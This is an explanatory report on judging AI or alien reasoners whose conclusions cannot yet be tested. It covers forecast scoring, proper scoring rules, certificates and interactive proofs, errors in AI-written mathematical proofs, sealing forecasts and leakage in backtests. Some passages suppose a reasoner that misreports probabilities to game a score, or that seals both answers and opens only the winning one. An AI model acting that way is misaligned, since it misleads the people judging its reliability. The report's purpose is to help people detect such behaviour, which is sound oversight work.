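# How to judge an AI or alien reasoner whose conclusions cannot yet be tested

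## Untested conclusions and the measures of reliability

An artificial intelligence system can give an answer that nobody can yet check, perhaps because it concerns the distant future or rests on an argument too long or too strange for people to follow. Someone still has to decide how far to believe it. Statisticians, weather forecasters and computer scientists have each worked out part of a method for judging such a system from outside, by checking how its earlier conclusions turned out.

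In the summer of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasting services how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. A group of philanthropists had just launched Intercept, which *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) presents as a $500 million bet on ending colds and flu. Alexander reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 of credit to return 7%, with a list of 212 sources, and its competitor Preseen returned 8.8%. A human superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record at predicting events) put the chance at 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. The three answers agree closely, but nobody can score them before 2040 unless Intercept succeeds early.

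The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since all three forecasters could draw on the same public material and share its mistakes. FutureSearch also gave reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, Intercept's products are at least five to seven years from market, and few people will take a regular spray against a mild illness. Readers can check some of this. Ransohoff and colleagues aim for a preventative that stops more than 75% of symptomatic infections and reaches about 60% of people. Multiplying the two gives a direct reduction of about 45%, a little short of half, before allowing for reduced spread or for the air-cleaning equipment that Intercept also wants to fund. Such checks can expose a bad argument, but they cannot show that 7% is right and 2% or 20% is wrong.

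### The reasoner, the judge and the alien

In this report, the reasoner is the system being judged. It may be an AI model, an alien or any other process that draws conclusions from information. The judge is the person or body that must decide how far to believe the reasoner, and sees only its inputs and outputs. An untested conclusion is a claim that the judge cannot check when the reasoner makes it, and the outcome is the later fact that settles whether the claim is true.

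Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* compares the judge to a student marking the teacher's solution. Most people can spot an error in a first-grader's arithmetic but not in doctoral mathematics. Even a simple task can take too long to check, since verifying a fluent summary of a book may require reading the book.

It helps a student more than it seems to that the teacher is human. People judging a human expert know roughly what the expert has seen and lived through, a background they don't share with an alien. They also have no shared language of reasons with an alien. When a doctor explains a diagnosis, a colleague can tell if a step is missing, but an alien's explanation might refer to nothing the judge recognises, or might be tailored to human listeners and have little connection to the process that produced the answer. Long experience has also taught people where other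 people go wrong, so they know where to probe, but it gives them no way to predict an alien's errors.

Present AI systems are partly alien. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, notes that language models lack the tacit knowledge people gain from living about how things tend to go. It also lists their faults as forecasters (misapplied probability, overconfidence, missed connections) and adds that humans have the same ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a less familiar fault. About a year before that post, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones, apparently because of some "weird misunderstanding" of the concept. A judge used to human experts might not have thought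 to test for that. A purely alien reasoner is a useful limiting case, because any method that works on it doesn't require the judge to follow the reasoner's thoughts.

### Four kinds of conclusion

What a judge can do with a conclusion depends on when, if ever, it meets a fact.

Some conclusions can be checked now. Huyen gives the example of AI-written code that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A judge can run it on 15 and 20 without knowing how it works, and if the result isn't 5, the code is wrong. A correct result shows only that the code works for that pair, so programmers test many pairs.

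Other conclusions can be checked with a certificate, which is evidence supplied with the conclusion that lets a weaker judge check it without trusting its source. For example, the reasoner might claim that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding that out unaided takes a search, but if the reasoner supplies the factors 83 and 97, a schoolchild can confirm the claim by multiplying them.

The colds forecast is an example of a conclusion settled later, and how much later matters a good deal. The colds question has a horizon of about fourteen years. Questions in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament that an AI first won on 5 September 2026, have a four-month horizon, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

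Some conclusions are never settled. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of whether a Democratic election victory harms the American economy. We can observe whether the Democrats win in 2026 and whether the economy is bad in 2027. But voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, in which case the two would occur together even if the victory did no harm. Settling the causal question would require a copy of the country in which the other party won. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, cannot pay out on such a question, but an AI forecaster will still answer it and attach a probability.

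Which of these kinds a conclusion belongs to depends on the judge and the wording. A specialist may be able to check a proof now that a layman must take on trust. The colds question, which should be settled later, could turn out never to be settled. FutureSearch warned in its answer that measurement "may be impossible", because the United States does not routinely count colds across the population and the pandemic distorted the years that would serve as a baseline. The wording matters because the total number of colds could halve while just as many people as before catch at least one a year. A judge in 2040 could then score the same forecast as right or wrong if its meaning had not been fixed in advance.

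### One conclusion and the process behind it

If colds do halve by 2040, that alone won't show that the 7% estimate was wrong, because events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about high probabilities: predictions made with 95% confidence should be wrong 5% of the time. Tossing a coin will give the correct answer to about half of all yes-or-no questions, and those correct answers are as true as an expert's.

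While a conclusion remains untested, a judge cannot tell whether it is true and has to rely on what is known about the process that produced it. Reliability is a property of that process, and it can be observed only over many conclusions.

How much a record of predictions can show depends on how many of them could have failed separately. Alexander recounts that the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) within the year, and he counts this among a series of forecasts that underestimated AI progress. One such miss is consistent with good forecasting, but a string of misses in the same direction looks more like a fault in the process. Some experts still count the string as one large miss, because AI capabilities tend to advance together.

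### Calibration and discrimination

A track record is the full list of a reasoner's settled claims, both right and wrong, with the probability the reasoner gave each one. Two properties of this record matter most.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. In an example from *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), when a forecaster gives events a probability of about 80%, they should happen about 80% of the time. The paper examines 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from a leading European system that combines 52 runs of a weather model. When the stated chance of rain was between 17% and 38%, rain fell only 12.5% of the time, so the system overstated the chance of rain in that range during the one season studied.

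Discrimination, which the technical literature also calls resolution, is how well a reasoner separates the claims that prove true from those that prove false. A reasoner can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly, or the reverse. In a set of ten forecasts in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% on all ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used the forecasts to tell the rainy occasions from the dry ones, even after relabelling them. Poor calibration is easier to correct. If a reasoner gives 60% to everything that proves true and 55% to everything that proves false, its numbers are badly off, but a judge who has noticed the pattern can relabel them and use them to separate the true claims from the false.

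### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Write p for the probability that the reasoner gave to a claim, and y for the outcome, 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Then:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln p if the claim proved true, −ln(1 − p) if it proved false

The judge averages either score over all settled claims, and a lower average is better. Brier, of the United States Weather Bureau, published his score in 1950. He added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice those of the version given here. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the logarithmic score to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

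Here is an invented reasoner with three settled claims:

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | true | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| B | 70% | false | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| C | 20% | false | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The reasoner did better than if it had given every claim 50%, which would have produced a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. Claim B accounts for most of the penalty on both measures. The two scores diverge at extreme probabilities. Had the reasoner given claim B 99%, its Brier score on that claim would have been 0.98 and its logarithmic score 4.61. At 100%, the Brier score reaches its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic score is infinite, and no number of later successes can bring the average down. The choice between the two scores depends on how severely a judge thinks an error made with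 complete certainty should be penalized.

An average score mixes calibration with discrimination, and evaluators often want them apart. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes the usual division into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast, which gives every claim the same probability, normally the overall frequency of true claims. It measures how hard the questions were and does not depend on the reasoner. Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate the other two by first replacing the stated probabilities with observed frequencies, without ever placing a claim below one that had a lower stated probability. Miscalibration is how much this correction improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant one.

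In the example, one claim in three proved true, so the constant forecast is 33% and uncertainty is 0.22. The only true claim had the highest probability, so the correction yields 0, 0 and 1, with a perfect score of zero. Miscalibration is therefore 0.18 and discrimination 0.22. By these measures, the reasoner discriminates perfectly but its probabilities are poorly calibrated. The perfect discrimination is very weak evidence of skill, however, because a random ordering of three claims would also put the true one on top one time in three.

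### Why the honest probability is the best answer

A reasoner that knows it will be scored might do better by reporting something other than what it believes. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. Let p now be the probability that the reasoner believes and q the one that it reports:

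expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a reasoner believes a claim has probability p but reports q, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. Misreporting adds only the second term, as *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) also states, and that term is zero only when q equals p. A reasoner that believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 90% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, meaning that only reporting its actual belief gives the reasoner the best expected score.

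Many natural-looking scoring rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, a reasoner that believes a claim is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule rewards overstating confidence. Counting the percentage of correct answers is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

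The proof assumes that the reasoner wants a good score. An alien might not care about its score, or might care more about something else. An honest probability can also be poorly informed.

A reasoner's score also depends on how difficult the questions are. Astral Codex Ten points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. Gneiting and Raftery hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Where the sets differ, forecasters often use a skill score, which compares the reasoner with a simple baseline, such as always forecasting the overall frequency. The skill score is one minus the ratio of the reasoner's score to the baseline's. It is 1 for a perfect record, 0 for a reasoner that only equals the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. The invented reasoner has a skill score of 0.19. Brier's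 ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale against 0.42 for a constant 30%, have a skill score of 0.55. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, though for the Brier score the gain from gaming them shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

The colds forecasts will be scored in 2040 if someone can measure the rate of colds. If the rate has not halved by then, FutureSearch will receive a Brier score of 0.005 and Preseen one of 0.008. If it has, they will receive 0.86 and 0.83. Either way, the scores will barely distinguish the two forecasts after fourteen years of waiting.

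## Check what can be proved without trusting the reasoner

Multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8,051, which proves that 8,051 is not prime, whoever supplied the factors. As numbers grow, finding factors gets harder much faster than checking them. If a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, finding them by trying one divisor after another could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Better methods exist, but no publicly known one would finish in a useful time on today's computers. Checking the factors takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications (300 × 300), which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The check would be just as convincing if an alien had found the factors by a method unknown on Earth or copied them from someone else.

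A system of certificates needs two properties. Completeness means that every true claim has a certificate the judge will accept, and soundness means that no false claim has one. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. A judge who distrusts the reasoner depends on soundness. If the reasoner fails to supply a valid certificate, its claim may still be true. For example, it may correctly claim that a number can be factored but give the wrong factors. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) similarly points out that a checker can conclusively accept or reject an AI system's candidate proof however the system arrived at it, but no checker can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

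### Proof by questioning

Some true claims have no short certificate that anyone knows of. Suppose a being claims to have solved chess and found that White can force a win. The obvious certificate is a complete strategy, with a reply to everything Black might do, but it would be far too long to write down or read. If the being played a thousand games as White and won them all, that would show it is very strong, but not that White can force a win, because there may be a defence that none of its opponents found.

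In an interactive proof, the judge asks the reasoner a series of partly random questions, designed so that anyone defending a false claim will almost certainly get caught. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a judge can check this way with a randomised computer and limited time, however powerful or dishonest the reasoner is. "Limited" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Games with a cap on the number of moves belong to PSPACE because a computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse its memory, though the search may take a very long time.

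In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the two classes, IP and PSPACE, are the same. A judge with a modest computer can therefore check answers that would take the same computer an astronomically long time to find.

The proof turns the claim into arithmetic. If 1 stands for a White win and 0 for anything else, "for every reply by Black" becomes multiplication, since a product of ones and zeros is 1 only if every factor is 1. "There is a move for White" becomes a form of addition. The judge can easily calculate the resulting formula at any single point, but it has far too many values for the judge to add up.

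A miniature version uses the formula g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four combinations of x and y give the values 1, 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. In this example, four numbers are too many for the judge to add, and the reasoner falsely claims that the total is 10.

1. The judge asks for the total as a function of x, with the two values of y already added together. The true answer is 5x + 2, which gives 2 and 7 at x = 0 and x = 1, and so adds up to 9. That would expose the lie, so the reasoner sends 6x + 2, which adds up to 10.
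2. The judge picks a random number, say x = 4. The reasoner must now defend a total of 26 for that value of x, when the true total is 22.
3. The judge asks for the formula at x = 4 as a function of y. The true answer is 4y + 9, which adds up to 22. The reasoner needs 26 and sends 4y + 11.
4. The judge picks y = 7. The reasoner's function gives 39, but the judge works out g(4, 7) directly, gets 37 and rejects the claim.

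The false function in the first step would have survived only if the judge had picked x = 0, where 6x + 2 and 5x + 2 are equal. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a judge who picks from a large enough range will almost never hit one of them. With 100 variables, polynomials of degree 3 and a range of about a billion numbers, a lie gets through with a probability of at most 300 in a billion. Adding up the values directly would mean about 10³⁰ terms. (The real protocol works with remainders after division by a large prime, and for games it needs extra steps to keep the polynomials small.)

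A judge who ran this protocol on the chess claim would become almost certain that White can force a win, but would not know how. The questions have to be random, because a reasoner that knew them in advance could prepare false answers to fit them. IP = PSPACE concerns families of problems of growing size, such as chess on ever larger boards with a cap on the number of moves. The protocol also works on the ordinary board, but the reasoner would have to calculate the gigantic sums behind each answer as well as play perfectly.

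### Bob and the extraterrestrial

Interactive proofs assume that the judge and the reasoner understand each other's messages. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, dropped that assumption. In their example, Alice is an extraterrestrial with unlimited computing power who makes contact by radio. Bob has an ordinary randomised computer and wants help with a hard yes-or-no problem, such as whether his computer has a virus. They have no common language. If Alice used "left" for "right" and "clockwise" for "anticlockwise", they could have a conversation that seemed sensible to both and never discover the swap. Juba and Sudan therefore ask only whether Bob gets correct answers, not whether he understands Alice.

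No method could work unless Alice is helpful in some sense. By their definition, she is helpful if some Bob with limited computing time could use her replies to answer correctly at least two times in three, whatever messages had passed before. The condition about earlier messages excludes an Alice who tosses a secret coin in each round and reverses her answer if it lands heads. Bob could not work out the right answers from her replies because he doesn't know the coin tosses, though anyone who knew them could.

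The positive theorem covers the hardest problems in PSPACE, those to which every other problem in the class reduces. For each of these problems, the same Bob can get correct answers from any helpful Alice. He tries the possible interpretations of her messages one at a time. Under each, he treats her as the reasoner in an interactive proof and questions her. If her answers fail verification, he tries the next interpretation. Once a proof succeeds, he can rely on the result even if he has misread everything else she sent, because a false answer would almost certainly have failed under any interpretation. Since he may run many tests, he must make each one strict enough that a false answer is unlikely to pass any of them. This precaution also protects him from a malicious Alice.

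The negative theorem concerns problems outside PSPACE. Suppose Bob knows that Alice is helpful but not which language she uses, so he could equally meet any Alice or one who sends the same messages through a different dictionary. Then every method Bob could adopt fails with some helpful Alice. She need not be lying, since a Bob who knew her language would do well with her. Juba and Sudan show that, for each method, there is a helpful Alice with whom Bob reaches only verdicts that a PSPACE computation could have produced without her. If the problem lies outside PSPACE, those verdicts cannot all be right.

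Even the positive theorem is far from practical. Bob's running time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that would interpret Alice for him. If that program is 20 bits long, he has about a million candidates to try. At 100 bits he has about 10³⁰, and an interpreter for any real language would be much longer. Juba and Sudan also prove that exponential running time is unavoidable in their model, assuming, as is widely believed, that randomised computers cannot quickly solve every problem in PSPACE unaided. Bob could avoid the search if someone he trusted, who knew both languages, gave him the interpreter.

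These results justify a limited scepticism about advice that nobody can verify. A judge who can neither check the advice nor count on knowing the adviser's language has no method guaranteed to work with every helpful adviser. The advice may still be right, and the judge may still do well with a particular adviser. The theorem shows that for each Bob there is an Alice who would mislead him, but it gives no estimate of how common such Alices are. It also applies less strongly to an AI model trained on human writing, which shares most of our language, though a swap like "left" and "right" could still go unnoticed in concepts that nobody has tested. A judge who later finds out how some of the adviser's answers turned out also has evidence that Bob lacks, because Bob learns only from his conversation with Alice.

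### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is now the main field in which AI-supplied certificates are tested. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Some of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof.

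The same article reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The model's failures on other problems are irrelevant to a result that has a sound Lean proof, just as they would be to a pair of factors. But when there is no such proof, they matter a good deal, because a reader who cannot follow the argument has to rely on how often the model is right. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model could not solve.

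The first refutations came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument in one paper and the construction used in two others derived from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting the claims in others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae credits outside experts. The seventeen manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, since nobody could have read most of the others in a day.

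Confirming results takes longer than refuting them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, went through thirty of the manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae, he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, and he warned that acceptance would take time. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the half or more that have no Lean proof. His forecast is useful, but a reader cannot use it to tell which manuscripts are sound.

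Human checking on this scale would need many mathematicians. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* describes how nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened an earlier OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine readers for each of the 372 families would mean more than 3,300 assignments. The writing also makes checking harder. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

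Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but an argument that passes may still be wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI checker for mathematical arguments, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. A report of a specific error can be useful even from an untrusted checker, because an expert can examine the line in question, whereas a report of no errors gives the expert nothing specific to examine.

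### What a formal proof leaves open

A Lean proof removes the need to trust the reasoner's argument, provided that someone runs the check. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 families and labelled 19 of them as having a formal proof of the main result. It warned that the labels do not mean anyone had compiled the code or traced all its dependencies. Whoever runs the check also has to look for extra axioms and for Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets an author leave a gap in a proof.

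Even a complete and correct proof may prove the wrong thing, because the formal statement can differ from the one mathematicians had in mind. They call this misformalisation. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI system Aristotle had solved problem 124 on the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a proof that passed a proof checker. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out an important hypothesis in two of them. Experts had overlooked the omission for years. Without the hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, and Aristotle had proved this easier version.

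Such slips are common enough to matter. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 published theorems that researchers translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In 7 more cases, the published theorem was itself false as stated because the paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. A public collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 corrections of this type. A judge who accepts a Lean proof without reading the statement is therefore trusting the translation instead of the proof. That is still progress, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, although it may depend on long chains of definitions.

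The formal proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The claim, which is true, is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, a chatbot returned a correct proof based on the correct factors. Lean accepted it, and a user who looked no further might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

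Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, announced in September, before the 722 manuscripts. One step in the written paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five, and it is proved differently. They argue that the Lean code therefore does not establish that the written proof is correct, but they take no position on whether it is. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

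A judge who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written proof and compare the formal statement with the original problem. Five physicists did this in November 2026 for another OpenAI result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted the result after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. OpenAI convened the committee, so an outsider has some reason to repeat the comparison, and can do so using the code the committee has published.

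A certificate can make a conclusion safe to use without making it easier to understand. Mathematicians usually want to understand a theorem as well as know that it is true. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages.

### Why physical claims seldom carry certificates

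The methods so far work because the judge has all the information needed to settle the claim. For example, the calculation alone settles whether 83 times 97 is 8,051. But whether colds will halve by 2040 depends on future viruses, products and habits, and a judge in 2026 cannot have that information. A reasoner could prove in Lean that Intercept's targets for effectiveness and uptake multiply to a 45% reduction, but the proof would not make the targets any more likely to be met.

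Theoretical physics has the same gap, because a consistent theory can still be false of the world, and no proof from its axioms would reveal that. The new proof about Yang–Mills theory concerns its mathematical consistency. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match measurements very accurately.

Some physical claims come with something close to a certificate. If an alien says that a metal box lies two metres below a particular spot, the judge can check by digging, even though finding the spot may have taken extraordinary knowledge. In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2008) extend their theory to goals of this kind, such as getting an unfamiliar printer to print a page. Their main result is that Bob can achieve a goal without a common language if and only if there is a suitable related goal whose success he can verify. With a printer, he can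 try different commands and see what comes out.

One observation can settle a question about a box and a printer that are both within reach. No single observation could establish that a drug has no harmful effects over thirty years, because that claim covers many patients and many years. The judge can test whether a reasoner's physical claims are consistent with one another, but consistent claims can still be false. For most physical claims, the judge has to wait for the outcome.

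## Record each conclusion before its outcome is known

By the time an outcome is known, people may misremember what a forecaster said, and a loosely worded claim can fit almost any result. A judge can guard against both problems by writing down each conclusion in precise terms, with proof of the date.

### From a vague claim to a scorable one

Suppose a reasoner announces that an effective spray against colds is coming soon. Nobody could score this, because "soon" might mean two years or twenty, "effective" sets no standard, and "coming" could refer to a trial, an approval or a product in the shops. Here is one way to make the claim scorable, with an invented probability:

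| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Wording | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve a nasal spray for preventing the common cold in adults. |
| Deadline | 31 December 2032 |
| Settling source | The FDA's public lists of approved drugs and biological products, as they stand on 31 January 2033 |
| Unclear outcomes | Emergency authorisation does not count, and neither does approval against a single cold virus. If another agency has replaced the FDA, its lists apply. If no such lists exist, the claim is void. |
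| Probability | 15% |

The judge should fix the first four rows before asking for the probability, and should insist on a number, since "likely" could mean 55% or 95%. To test the wording, the judge can invent a few borderline outcomes and ask two people to decide separately whether the claim came true in each. If they disagree, the judge should add a line to the text. Making a claim precise also narrows it. This one doesn't cover how well the spray works, so a judge who cares about that needs a second claim, perhaps about the result of a trial.

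Even clearly worded claims can be recorded with the wrong outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that one automated method using web search made errors in 1 to 5% of cases. Such errors reward underconfident forecasts. If 5% of claims, chosen at random, are recorded with the wrong outcome, a claim that is 99% likely to be true has only a 94.1% chance of being recorded as true. A reasoner that knows this will score best by reporting 94.1%. Naming someone in advance to review disputed cases without seeing the forecasts should reduce these errors.

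### Sealing the claim and keeping the list

Publishing a claim where outsiders will archive it usually proves its date. But publication can influence the outcome or let other forecasters copy the answer. If either is a risk, the judge needs a seal that keeps the text secret and prevents anyone from changing it.

Astronomers once used anagrams to record their conclusions. In 1610 Galileo sent out 37 jumbled letters, which could be rearranged to spell out in Latin that he had observed the highest planet, Saturn, to be triple. He had seen its rings without recognising them. Johannes Kepler rearranged the same letters into a greeting to the twin offspring of Mars and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons. Mars does have two moons, but nobody saw them until 1877. The anagram could therefore be read as recording a discovery that Galileo had not made.

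A cryptographic hash function avoids the problem. The widely used SHA-256, for example, turns any text into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing a comma in the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find two texts that share one. The judge publishes the fingerprint now and the text later, and anyone can check that they match. The text should include a long random string. Otherwise, a rival who knows the rest of the wording could calculate the fingerprint for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

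Sealing forecasts does not stop a reasoner from leaving some out. It could seal one forecast of "yes" and another of "no" and open only the one that proved right. The judge should number the claims, publish the list of seals and eventually open every one. Withdrawn claims should stay on the list with the date of withdrawal, because a reasoner that can drop its failing claims can build a perfect record by guessing. Revisions should stay too, and the judge should decide beforehand which version to score, such as the one in force a month before the deadline. For an AI system, each entry should also record the exact model version, its instructions and tools, and whether the forecast is a single answer or an average of several.

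### Live records and backtests

A live record collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but it can take months or years. In a backtest, the judge asks the reasoner to forecast past events as though they had not yet happened, and can score the answers the same day. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post by a hobbyist who builds forecasting programs, puts the cost of one automated forecast at 5 to 15 cents, so a judge can afford to test many versions of a system on hundreds of old questions. The alternative for quick feedback was live two-week tournaments, which were limited to questions due to be answered in that time.

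Backtesting is also fast enough to let people score a system while it is still in use. The version of FutureSearch that gave 7% for the colds question will almost certainly be obsolete by 2040, so its live score will come too late to help anyone decide whether to use it.

The danger in a backtest is leakage, which occurs when information about an outcome reaches the reasoner before it answers. Forecasts recorded before the event avoid most leakage, though a forecaster can still copy the odds on a betting market. Organisers can also test the reasoner on existing but unpublished results, as they do in blind assessments of protein-structure prediction. For any other past outcome, the judge has to consider how the reasoner might have learned the answer.

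### Answers implied by the choice of questions

Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. You can safely say yes, because the visitor could grade your answer only if the discovery had already happened. Backtests can reveal answers in the same way. A judge in 2025 might test a reasoner on a question from 2021, such as whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A reasoner that knows the year of the test can infer that the answer is no without any information about her health. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so only a "no" could have been settled by 2025.

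A widely used dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues contained questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024. Some had much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Questions settled early in this way need no forecasting. A "no" on Sudan could not be confirmed until 2036, so anyone who knows the question is already settled can infer a "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that such questions made up at least 3.8% of the dataset. In another dataset the share was at least 10%. The remedy is to include a question only if the judge could by now have confirmed every possible answer.

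Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different fault, because news reports mostly describe things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, so the fact that someone wrote the question suggests that the answer is yes.

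A judge can measure how much the questions reveal about their own answers by training a weak program on some of them and testing it on the rest, with no other information. Paleka and colleagues did this with a small language model from 2021. It correctly answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the news-based dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions that people posed in advance on forecasting sites, its accuracy was only 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

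### Search results from after the date

Many forecasting systems search the web, and their developers try to keep later information out of backtests by asking the search engine for pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 393 settled Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They set the date limit to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question through Google. A language model then rated each page for information from after that date. Its ratings matched those of human annotators exactly in 76% of a sample, and most of the others were one grade apart.

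A third of the pages contained information from after the date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence of the outcome, and for 41% at least one page stated it. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which the information got through:

- Site owners had updated old pages. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
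- A box of related articles contained recent news. Beside an article from 2016 was a headline about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- A page's silence was informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that none had broken out by 2024.
- The page carried the wrong date. One that claimed its last update was in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

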